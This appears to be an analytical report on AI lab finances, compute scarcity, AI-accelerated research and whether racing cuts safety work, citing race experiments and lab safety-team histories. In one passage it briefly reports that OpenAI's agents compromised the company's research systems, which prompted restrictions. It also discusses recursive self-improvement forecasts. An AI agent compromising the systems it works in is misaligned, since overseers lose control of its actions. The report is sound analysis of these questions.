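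Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. At the slower rate, revenue would still grow to 4.7 times its size in a year. Costs are more worrying. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is nearly 59 cents for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. The company blames compute that it rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, Nolan reports.

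This makes the commitments look less reckless than their size suggests, since Anthropic expects long contracts to lower its costs. But it gets those lower prices by taking on a fixed obligation. A company with a five-year lease can't stop renting when customers leave, as it could if it rented by the month.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion in nine months is weaker evidence of a bubble than it looks. AP reports that $94 billion of it was an accounting charge connected with financing agreements. Much of the charge came from convertible notes, which are debts that the holder can exchange for shares. When a company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss.

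OpenAI's autumn is better evidence for the skeptics. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, Forlini reports, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below what the company had expected. Anonymous sources blamed at least part of this on the poor reception of its new model, GPT-6.2. In October, OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to 吕. By December, it had lowered both numbers and was still struggling to raise $20 billion.

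OpenAI disputes that it has stalled, and told Forlini that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. The plateau may also be short, since the evidence for it covers only two months. The $50 billion figure is about two and a half times OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025, slightly better than the 2.2-fold growth it was reportedly budgeting for. The company seems to have disappointed investors by falling short of expectations it had raised during the year.

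### Chips that wear out before the loan does

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper from Georgetown University, makes a more structural version of the bubble argument. It starts from an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI companies' revenue in 2030 will be about $800 billion less than they need to fund their capital spending. The paper raises this shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion because it argues that AI chips are useful for only one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six.

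Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips and earns $25 billion a year from them before counting their cost. If it spreads that cost over six years, it subtracts $10 billion a year and reports a profit of $15 billion. If the chips last only two years, the true cost is $30 billion a year, and the company is losing $5 billion. The paper calls the difference between the reported profit and the true loss a "capital subsidy", because apparent profits make it easier to raise money and to win customers with low prices.

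The paper offers both physical and economic evidence that chips have short useful lives. An unnamed Google engineer estimated that heavily used chips survive one to two years, or three at most. The paper also calculates that answering a request on three-year-old chips costs about five times as much as on new ones, so older chips become uncompetitive while they still work.

Events in 2026 count against this argument. If old chips lost value that quickly, rental prices should have fallen early in the year, but they rose. When compute is scarce, even inefficient chips earn money. The paper also assumes that AI capabilities were leveling off, which the coding agents and the proofs have contradicted. The paper could still prove right if chips become plentiful. Anthropic would then be paying rent in the fifth year of its lease for hardware that its competitors had already replaced.

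The paper's warning about circular financing has held up better. In the late 1990s, makers of telecommunications equipment lent their customers money to buy more equipment. The sales looked like demand until the customers failed and the loans went bad. Broadcom's promise is not a loan, but it affects orders in a similar way, because some TPU purchases might not happen without it. The paper adds that the cables and networks left over from the telecom crash stayed useful for decades, and new companies could buy them cheaply. Surplus AI chips would age too fast to give newcomers the same opportunity.

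Valuations require even more optimism than the debts do. The research firm New Constructs calculated that a valuation of $2 trillion, which Anthropic was hoping for in October, would require $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035. 吕 reports that this is 1.4 times the current combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle. In New Constructs' low scenario, Anthropic is worth $144 billion.

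Defenders reply that the labs' losses are a choice. Xie Siyuan, an investor at Yijing Capital, told 吕 that if companies everywhere stopped investing in larger models, the leading labs would quickly show how profitable they can be. That is plausible if the whole industry stopped, but a single lab that stopped would soon be selling an outdated product. OpenAI's experience in the autumn suggests that customers notice quickly when a rival's model is better.

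The loop between results and capital can be real and still attract too much money. Revenue has grown faster than the labs predicted, which suggests that the demand is real. But spending commitments have grown on the assumption that revenue will keep rising this quickly for years. If growth slowed to the rate of an ordinary successful company, many of those commitments would become unaffordable.

### Which results move money

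Paying customers have the clearest effect on investment. Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day, while major American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI, whose sales were growing more slowly, could not easily raise a quarter of what Anthropic had collected, even though OpenAI's mathematics results in October were more celebrated.

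Investors also seem to pay a fairly consistent price for those sales. Anthropic's valuation at its listing was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI wanted in October was 28 times its run rate by its own accounting, but 20 times by Anthropic's method. In March, when growth was faster, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, about 34 times the run rate it had passed a month earlier.

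A new ability matters to investors mainly when customers want to buy it. The industry's largest increase in revenue came within months after coding agents became able to finish useful work. The proofs were arguably a greater intellectual achievement, but few businesses need them. They may still matter in the long run by convincing investors that AI will be able to do research, or by attracting scientists to a lab, but no such effect is visible in the funding of autumn 2026.

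The effect of results also depends on the kind of capital. Shareholders will invest on a forecast because their gains have no limit if a lab succeeds. Lenders get back only the loan and interest however well the lab does, so they care most about what happens if it fails. This is why OpenAI could raise its first billion dollars on an idea, while Anthropic, with billions in sales, needed help from Broadcom and Google to borrow on good terms.

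Labs with rich parent companies could once rely on their parents' money instead of having to convince outsiders to fund them, but that is changing. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Companies that spend more than their operations bring in also have to convince outsiders to fund them, sell other assets, or spend less.

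Disappointing results reduce the supply of money, but slowly. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate, it could go almost three years without raising more money. The labs have already contracted for much of the compute they will use in that time.

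## Does more capital still produce more capable models?

Money improves AI models by buying more compute and by paying for the people and experiments needed to find better ways to use it. Both still worked in late 2026, but each improvement costs more than the last, and rivals copy much of it within months.

### Where a dollar goes

Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's spending in 2025 can be compared with the accounts that two Chinese developers published when they listed their shares.

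| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Staff and other costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 38% |

Only a small part of R&D compute goes into the final training run, which produces the model customers use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models the company never releases. If Anthropic's split resembles OpenAI's, it spends about four cents of every dollar on final training runs.

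These shares are rough. Denain and Wu converted the number of calculations each released model needed into dollars, using assumptions about chip prices and how efficiently the chips ran. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, though that is a lower bound. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

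Still, the pattern holds for companies of very different sizes. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while MiniMax and Z.ai each spent around $200 million or less over a year. Most of a lab's research budget therefore goes toward learning what works, and a competitor who already knows this can skip many of the experiments. If followers do this, they should spend a larger share of their research budget on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

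### Diminishing returns, and what algorithms add

Under the scaling law from the first section, each tenfold increase in compute lowers a model's loss by the same percentage. A lab's progress will therefore slow if it adds the same number of chips every year.

Cheaper chips help only a little. AI chips have historically delivered about 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a lab with a fixed budget would wait almost nine years for a tenfold increase.

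Better algorithms help much more. Researchers often combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A training method that gets the same result from half the calculations has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) cites an estimate by Eth and Davidson that software progress doubles effective compute about every six months, or fourfold a year. The physical compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Together they multiply effective compute by 20 each year, and algorithms account for 46 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Other work that Sytsma cites puts the share from algorithms between 40 and 60 percent.

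Suppose a lab's training budget stops growing. Chips still get 30 percent better each year and algorithms get four times better, so effective compute grows 5.2-fold a year instead of 20-fold. That is a large slowdown, 45 percent on a logarithmic scale, but the lab's models would keep improving for quite a while without a bigger budget.

This calculation probably understates the effect of capital, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take up most of the R&D compute. A lab that can't afford more experiments will eventually find fewer improvements. Nobody has measured this dependence well, so it is safer to say that capital pays directly for about half of the growth in effective compute and indirectly for an unknown part of the rest.

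### An illustration of loop gain

The loop gain, G, is the fraction of one round's growth that the capital loop passes on to the next round. The numbers here are invented, and one round takes a year. Let g be the logarithm of the factor by which compute spending grows in a year, and let p be the push from outside capital, meaning investment that would have come whatever last year's results were. Then

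g this year = G × g last year + p

Suppose G is 0.6 and the push from outside capital alone would double spending every year, so p = ln 2 = 0.69. Growth settles where the two sides balance, at g = 0.69/(1 − 0.6) = 1.73, which means spending grows 5.7-fold a year.

If outside money stops, spending growth slows gradually. Spending grows 2.8-fold in the first year without it, 1.9-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. The first year's growth could mislead an investor into thinking that the loop can sustain itself.

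If G were 1, spending would keep multiplying by 5.7 every year without any push. If the push continued, the yearly factor would double each year, from 5.7 to 11 to 23. If G were 1.2, growth would speed up even without a push, from 5.7-fold to 8-fold and then 12-fold. G can't stay at 1 or above, because spending would soon require more chips than the world can make.

It is hard to tell from past growth which case applies. Each row of this table describes a lab whose spending triples every year:

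| Loop gain | Yearly growth from the outside push alone | Growth in the first year without the push | Growth in the second year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.4-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.0-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.1-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 1 | none | 3-fold | 3-fold |

The four labs look identical as long as funding continues. OpenAI's data center capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with every row of the table.

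Accelerating revenue growth can also be misleading, because the total for several companies can accelerate when no single company's growth does. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, and faster still in 2026. In logarithms, each year's growth is about a third larger than the last, as a gain of 1.3 with no push would produce. Todd gives a simpler explanation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. If one company with 95 percent of revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and another with 5 percent grows tenfold every year, the total grows 3.8-fold in the first year and 5.5-fold in the third.

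A proper estimate of G would need each lab's compute spending over many years, dated by when it placed the orders, since a data center takes about two years to build. It would also need changes in funding unrelated to the lab's own results, such as those caused by a rise in interest rates. The fall in chip shares in October 2026 may have caused such a change. If the labs' new orders hardly slow in 2027, either G is high or the labs had large cash reserves, and their accounts should help distinguish the two.

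### Running out of chips to rent

The illustration assumes that a lab can always buy more compute. This has mostly been true so far, because the five largest labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute could grow faster than the total supply by taking over chips that would otherwise have gone to others.

AI labs can't keep expanding their compute faster than the world's supply for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at that time. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent within five. All five labs together would reach the limit sooner. If they start with 45 percent and grow at the same pace, they would need all of the world's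 AI compute in less than three years.

After that, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A trillion dollars is about 1 percent of the world's output, so after three doublings the spending would equal about 8 percent of today's output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. But it doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and labs can train new models with the compute they have.

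In 2026, demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was already growing faster than the capacity to supply them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put demand growth at about tenfold a year and capacity growth at three- to fourfold. Such a gap raises prices. If a lab doubles its spending while rental prices rise by 30 percent, it gets only 54 percent more compute, so the loop gain is lower when measured in chips than in dollars.

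Serving customers also uses chips that research needs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic schedules training around customers' busiest hours and has capped usage at peak times. A very successful model can therefore leave less compute for its successor until new data centers open. A lab could avoid this by ordering far more compute than it expects to need, but Axios quotes Amodei as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt the company.

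### What happens when a lab loses compute

Labs that want more money have a reason to exaggerate how much compute matters. The effects of chip restrictions are better evidence than the labs' claims, because restrictions change a lab's compute without changing its ideas.

Chinese developers have got around American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these rented chips entirely, the Business Times reported in "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI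 model development" (November 2026).

That forecast comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot may gain from portraying the rule as harmful. It also leaves out how much compute the company would have left, which is needed to calculate the return on each chip. But Moonshot still expects a long delay even though, as a follower, it can learn from the leaders' results, which suggests that good ideas don't make up for missing chips, at least in the short run.

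In the summer of 2026, after its agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to high-security environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the compute assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week. Teams working on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed compute, so the total hardly changed. Compute was scarce enough that researchers had other uses for it almost immediately.

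### A second loop, through research

The capital loop is slow because a lab has to win customers, persuade investors and wait for construction. Labs now also have a shorter loop, in which they use their models to do the research that produces better models. A lab can finish a model in spring and be using it by summer to debug the next model's training run, without first persuading an investor.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The October rate comes to more than half a million dollars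 over a working year. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks. Interviewees complained of poor research judgment and "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas the study sampled from GPT-6 Astra, but that agents helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

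More activity doesn't mean proportionally faster progress. Suppose coding and monitoring take half the time of a research project, and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If agents make the first half five times faster, the project takes 60 percent as long as before. Even if the first half took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. The lab needs more chips to shorten the wait for experiments. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink, so the second loop still depends on the first.

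METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best available measure of the overall effect. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

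*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and a larger share of the late-2025 speed-up to other causes. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) extrapolates from this that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear.

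Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) thinks such extrapolations depend too much on benchmarks. One benchmark-based reconstruction suggests that the best models of September 2026 could finish 27-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates that these tasks are 133 times as long as those agents complete with the same reliability inside OpenAI, which would make the real figure about 12 minutes, and finds that the gap is growing.

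Naam and METR could both be right. An agent that fails often is still useful to a researcher who can run several at once and discard the bad results, so research can speed up long before agents can work alone. But METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, where agents are strongest. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that a doubling on benchmarks means a doubling on every kind of task, and they count against the idea that labs are about to remove people from the research process.

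### How quickly others copy a lead

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026. The difference is about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag has grown slightly since October 2025 and is longer for cyber tasks.

Four months is a short lag for such a large difference in spending. Followers can read the leaders' publications, hear rumors, or study how a model behaves. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Even knowing that something is possible saves a follower from spending money on approaches that fail.

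More capital still produces more capable models, but the lead it buys doesn't last. A lab that spends billions on experiments can charge a premium for a few months before a cheaper alternative appears, and then it needs a better model. Cutting that spending is therefore expensive, even for a lab that is comfortably ahead.

The lag may understate the real lead, because developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks and labs have stronger models that they haven't released. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a follower that stays four months behind is twice as far behind in ability.

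### Whether an early lead can become permanent

Sytsma's report, written for the research organization RAND, examines whether a leader could nevertheless pull away for good. It models two economic blocs, such as rival groups of countries, and tracks the gaps between them in technology and in how widely each uses AI. A "decisive economic advantage" is a situation in which these gaps feed each other and keep growing. The simplest version, with plenty of chips and no remaining head start, has two equations:

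change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

When λx and λz are negative, each gap shrinks by itself as the follower catches up. The leader learns from using AI widely, at a rate β, and better technology leads to wider use, at a rate ρ. If both λs are negative, the lead grows when

βρ > λx × λz

The lead grows when the two gaps reinforce each other faster than they close. With both λs at −0.2, the right side is 0.04, so β and ρ need to be only a little over 0.2 each. An economy could therefore gain a lasting lead even if AI never improved itself. In another version of the model, where chips are scarce, a leader gains a lasting lead by spending its extra income on more hardware.

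Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, and only about 20 percent converged. In the most extreme, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96 percent of these cases λx was positive, meaning that a technological lead was self-reinforcing, as it might be if only the leader had automated AI research. Reinvestment in hardware explained nearly all of the remaining 4 percent.

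Sytsma drew λx uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so five-eighths of the simulations assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start, and these percentages aren't probabilities. Sytsma set the upper limit by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that the follower can't access a quarter of the speed-up.

The open-weight lag suggests that followers copy much faster than the simulations allow. A follower that progresses only by copying and stays four months behind gains three times the gap in a year, so its λx is −3. If half of its progress comes from its own discoveries, λx is −1.5. The fastest catch-up in Sytsma's range is −0.3. With λx at −3 and λz still at −0.2, β and ρ, if equal, must each be almost 0.8 for the lead to grow. Sytsma draws both evenly from between 0 and 1, and the lead would grow for about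 9 percent of such pairs, compared with 83 percent when λx is −0.2.

This comparison is only suggestive, because a benchmark score isn't the same as the quality of technology across an economy, and copying a model doesn't provide the chips to run it. Copying could slow if the leaders kept their best models to themselves or blocked distillation. Export controls are meant to widen the gap in hardware, where followers catch up more slowly.

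An early lead doesn't seem to have reinforced itself among the American labs either. OpenAI was clearly ahead after ChatGPT, and at the end of 2025 it probably had almost 1.5 times Anthropic's compute, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue in 2026. OpenAI's early success brought in enormous sums, but it also showed other investors what a rival lab might be worth.

Most of that happened before agents did much of the labs' research, so it is weak evidence about the second loop. If a lab keeps its best research agents to itself, its lead could start to grow on its own, and Sytsma's results suggest that waiting for proof would make that lead hard to stop. In the simulations where AI improved itself, a strong effort to deny the leader chips and slow its research, begun once the leader's income was five times the follower's, prevented the hundredfold gap only 12 percent of the time. The same effort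 worked 93 percent of the time when AI didn't improve itself.

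## Do labs cut safety effort when they race?

In the theoretical race models, a developer takes more risks when a rival is close. Labs publish too little about their safety work for outsiders to check this directly, but researchers have watched people play a simplified race for money and have studied scientists who race to publish. Neither group builds frontier AI, but it is much easier to see who was under pressure and how they responded.

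### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in the round itself:

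| Payoff to this player | Other player is safe | Other player is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This player is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| This player is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. The player with the most steps won a prize of 100, worth £2, and players who were level split it. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability of

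maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept the payoffs from the rounds.

The researchers' main preregistered predictions were that players would choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general taste for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

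The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. The difference between this group and the one with a maximum risk of 60 percent is barely significant. The new group also played months later, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the other group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other traits, the maximum risk has no significant effect.

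The maximum risk may have mattered so little because a player does better by being slightly less safe than the opponent whether it is 60 or 90 percent. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, its expected length, and the other player is always safe. A player who is also always safe ties and gets 59. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins by half a step and can expect about 103 if the maximum risk is 60 percent, or 99 if it is 90 percent. A narrow lead creates the same pressure in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

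The results that support the worry about racing come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. After an opponent's unsafe move, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. The figure is 1.8 or 1.9 in models that let the effects of past moves and race position depend on each other. It falls to about 1.3, and just misses statistical significance, in the kind of model the researchers had registered beforehand, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout. So part of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

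The evidence that falling behind makes players choose unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048 and 0.113). In the simpler models, the player who was ahead was, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

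Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment provides moderate evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness by acting recklessly themselves, even when they bear the risk. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show that rivalry itself makes people act less safely. That would require a comparison group that developed the same technology without a rival. The setback also harmed only the winner, whereas the AI disasters that worry people most would harm everyone.

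### The same game played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, compared with 56 percent for people. An opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race.

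The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, which bears on the claim that a crowded field is more dangerous. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to gamble, leaders chose the unsafe option more often than players in last place, 63 percent of the time compared with 50 percent.

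Some models may not understand the game well. When the researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model can therefore produce a believable series of moves without keeping track of who is winning. Because of these results, language models should be used cautiously as stand-ins for companies in simulated races. The results are not evidence about how companies behave.

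### Protein structures solved in a hurry

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, compete to publish first. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. These scores give economists a rare objective measure of the quality of work done in a race.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

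Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve. To check, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups that aim to map as many different protein structures as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have much less reason to race. The quality of their structures also falls as a protein's promise rises, but less steeply.

Human proteins provide another check, because they attract more competition than proteins from other species without being more complex. Hill and Stein estimate that the extra competition shortens the work by about two months and lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations. However, structures that actually ended up in a race were not measurably worse than the rest, which fits less well with the idea that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which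 recorded races measure poorly.

In an experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that another team was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those told of a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. But they planned only slightly fewer quality checks. An index of six checks was 3.4 percent lower, and the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiments, fell by 5 to 10 percent.

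Racing therefore cut the time by a third but barely reduced the planned checks. The biologists may have expected to save time in other ways or been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. If AI labs behave similarly, a racing lab would still run nearly every test but have less time to follow up on anything strange, so a list of the tests it ran would not show most of the effect.

Other scientists later recovered much of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers also repair faulty models after release. Moving faster and making repairs later may be acceptable for ordinary faults, but it would not help with an irreversible accident.

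The study is the best evidence that racing lowers the quality of technical work, and it depends on a comparison group of scientists who used the same methods but weren't in the race. Frontier AI has no such group because every lab with comparable models competes with the others, so outsiders have to infer the effect of competition from how each company changes over time.

### Safety budgets and testing time

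A lab that does less safety work than it promised may be responding to a rival, but at least two other causes are possible. Growth brings customers, investors and managers whose demands would compete with safety research even if the lab had no rivals. Leaders may also change their minds about which precautions are useful.

OpenAI made its best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. In its announcement, "Introducing Superalignment", the company promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to that point, for use over four years. TNW, a technology news site, describes the promise more broadly, as 20 percent of the company's compute.

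That wording meant that the promised compute became a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. A fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts that OpenAI had in 2023 is about 2 percent of what it had two years later. This estimate is rough because "secured" may have included chips ordered but not yet received. Still, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the team's share of its compute fell by more than half.

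OpenAI apparently did not keep its promise to give its Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to that share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TNW.

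Growth explains Leike's complaint at least as well as competition does. After ChatGPT, OpenAI had more customers than it could easily serve, and it would have been tempted to give them the chips even if it had no rivals. Rivals probably added to the temptation, since customers who had to wait could go elsewhere. Monthly records of how much compute each team requested and received would help separate the two explanations. If competition was the main cause, safety teams should have lost compute when a rival released a strong model, not only when customer demand rose.

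OpenAI has since closed or reorganized several other safety teams. TNW lists the AGI Readiness team, which ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company described the change as streamlining before a share listing. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team, and said it had strong research leaders in each area who reported to its head of safety.

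A reorganization can hide a cut, but it can also put safety staff closer to the people who make decisions. The number of safety staff, their compute and how often they delayed a launch would be better evidence than team names. Departures are also ambiguous for the field as a whole, because a rival lab may gain the experienced researcher who leaves. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* notes that John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024.

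Reports about testing time point more directly to competition. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time" that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to examine its newest models. A person familiar with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, said testers had six months to examine it. Some of the newspaper's sources blamed the shorter times on pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI attributed them to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

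Both explanations are plausible. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, and a company that replaces its best model every few months can't spend half a year testing each one. But even with automation, outside experts need time to learn how a new model behaves and to look for problems that no existing test covers.

This is one of the easier disputes to settle. For each release, a lab could publish the date it finished the model, the dates outsiders received it, and the problems testers found each week. If testing was shortest for models released just after a rival's launch, competition would be the likely cause. If testing time fell steadily regardless of when rivals launched models, automation would be the more likely cause. The weekly list of problems matters too, because a lab loses little by stopping early if testers have stopped finding anything.

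Even good data on testing before release would not fully measure labs' safety effort, because some dangers arise earlier in development, as the Hugging Face attack did.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some labs' safety rules take competition into account. In April 2025, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. The policy allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

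Anthropic's policy had included a similar exception since October 2024. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the total risk.

These clauses resemble a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han call "Conditionally Safe", in which a player starts out safe and then copies the opponent's last move. Two such players can stay safe indefinitely, but neither has promised to stay safe if one acts unsafely or wrongly believes that the other has. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than simple copying, and the company has promised to announce any adjustment. OpenAI's clause shows that it expected competition to put pressure on its standards, but not that it has lowered them.

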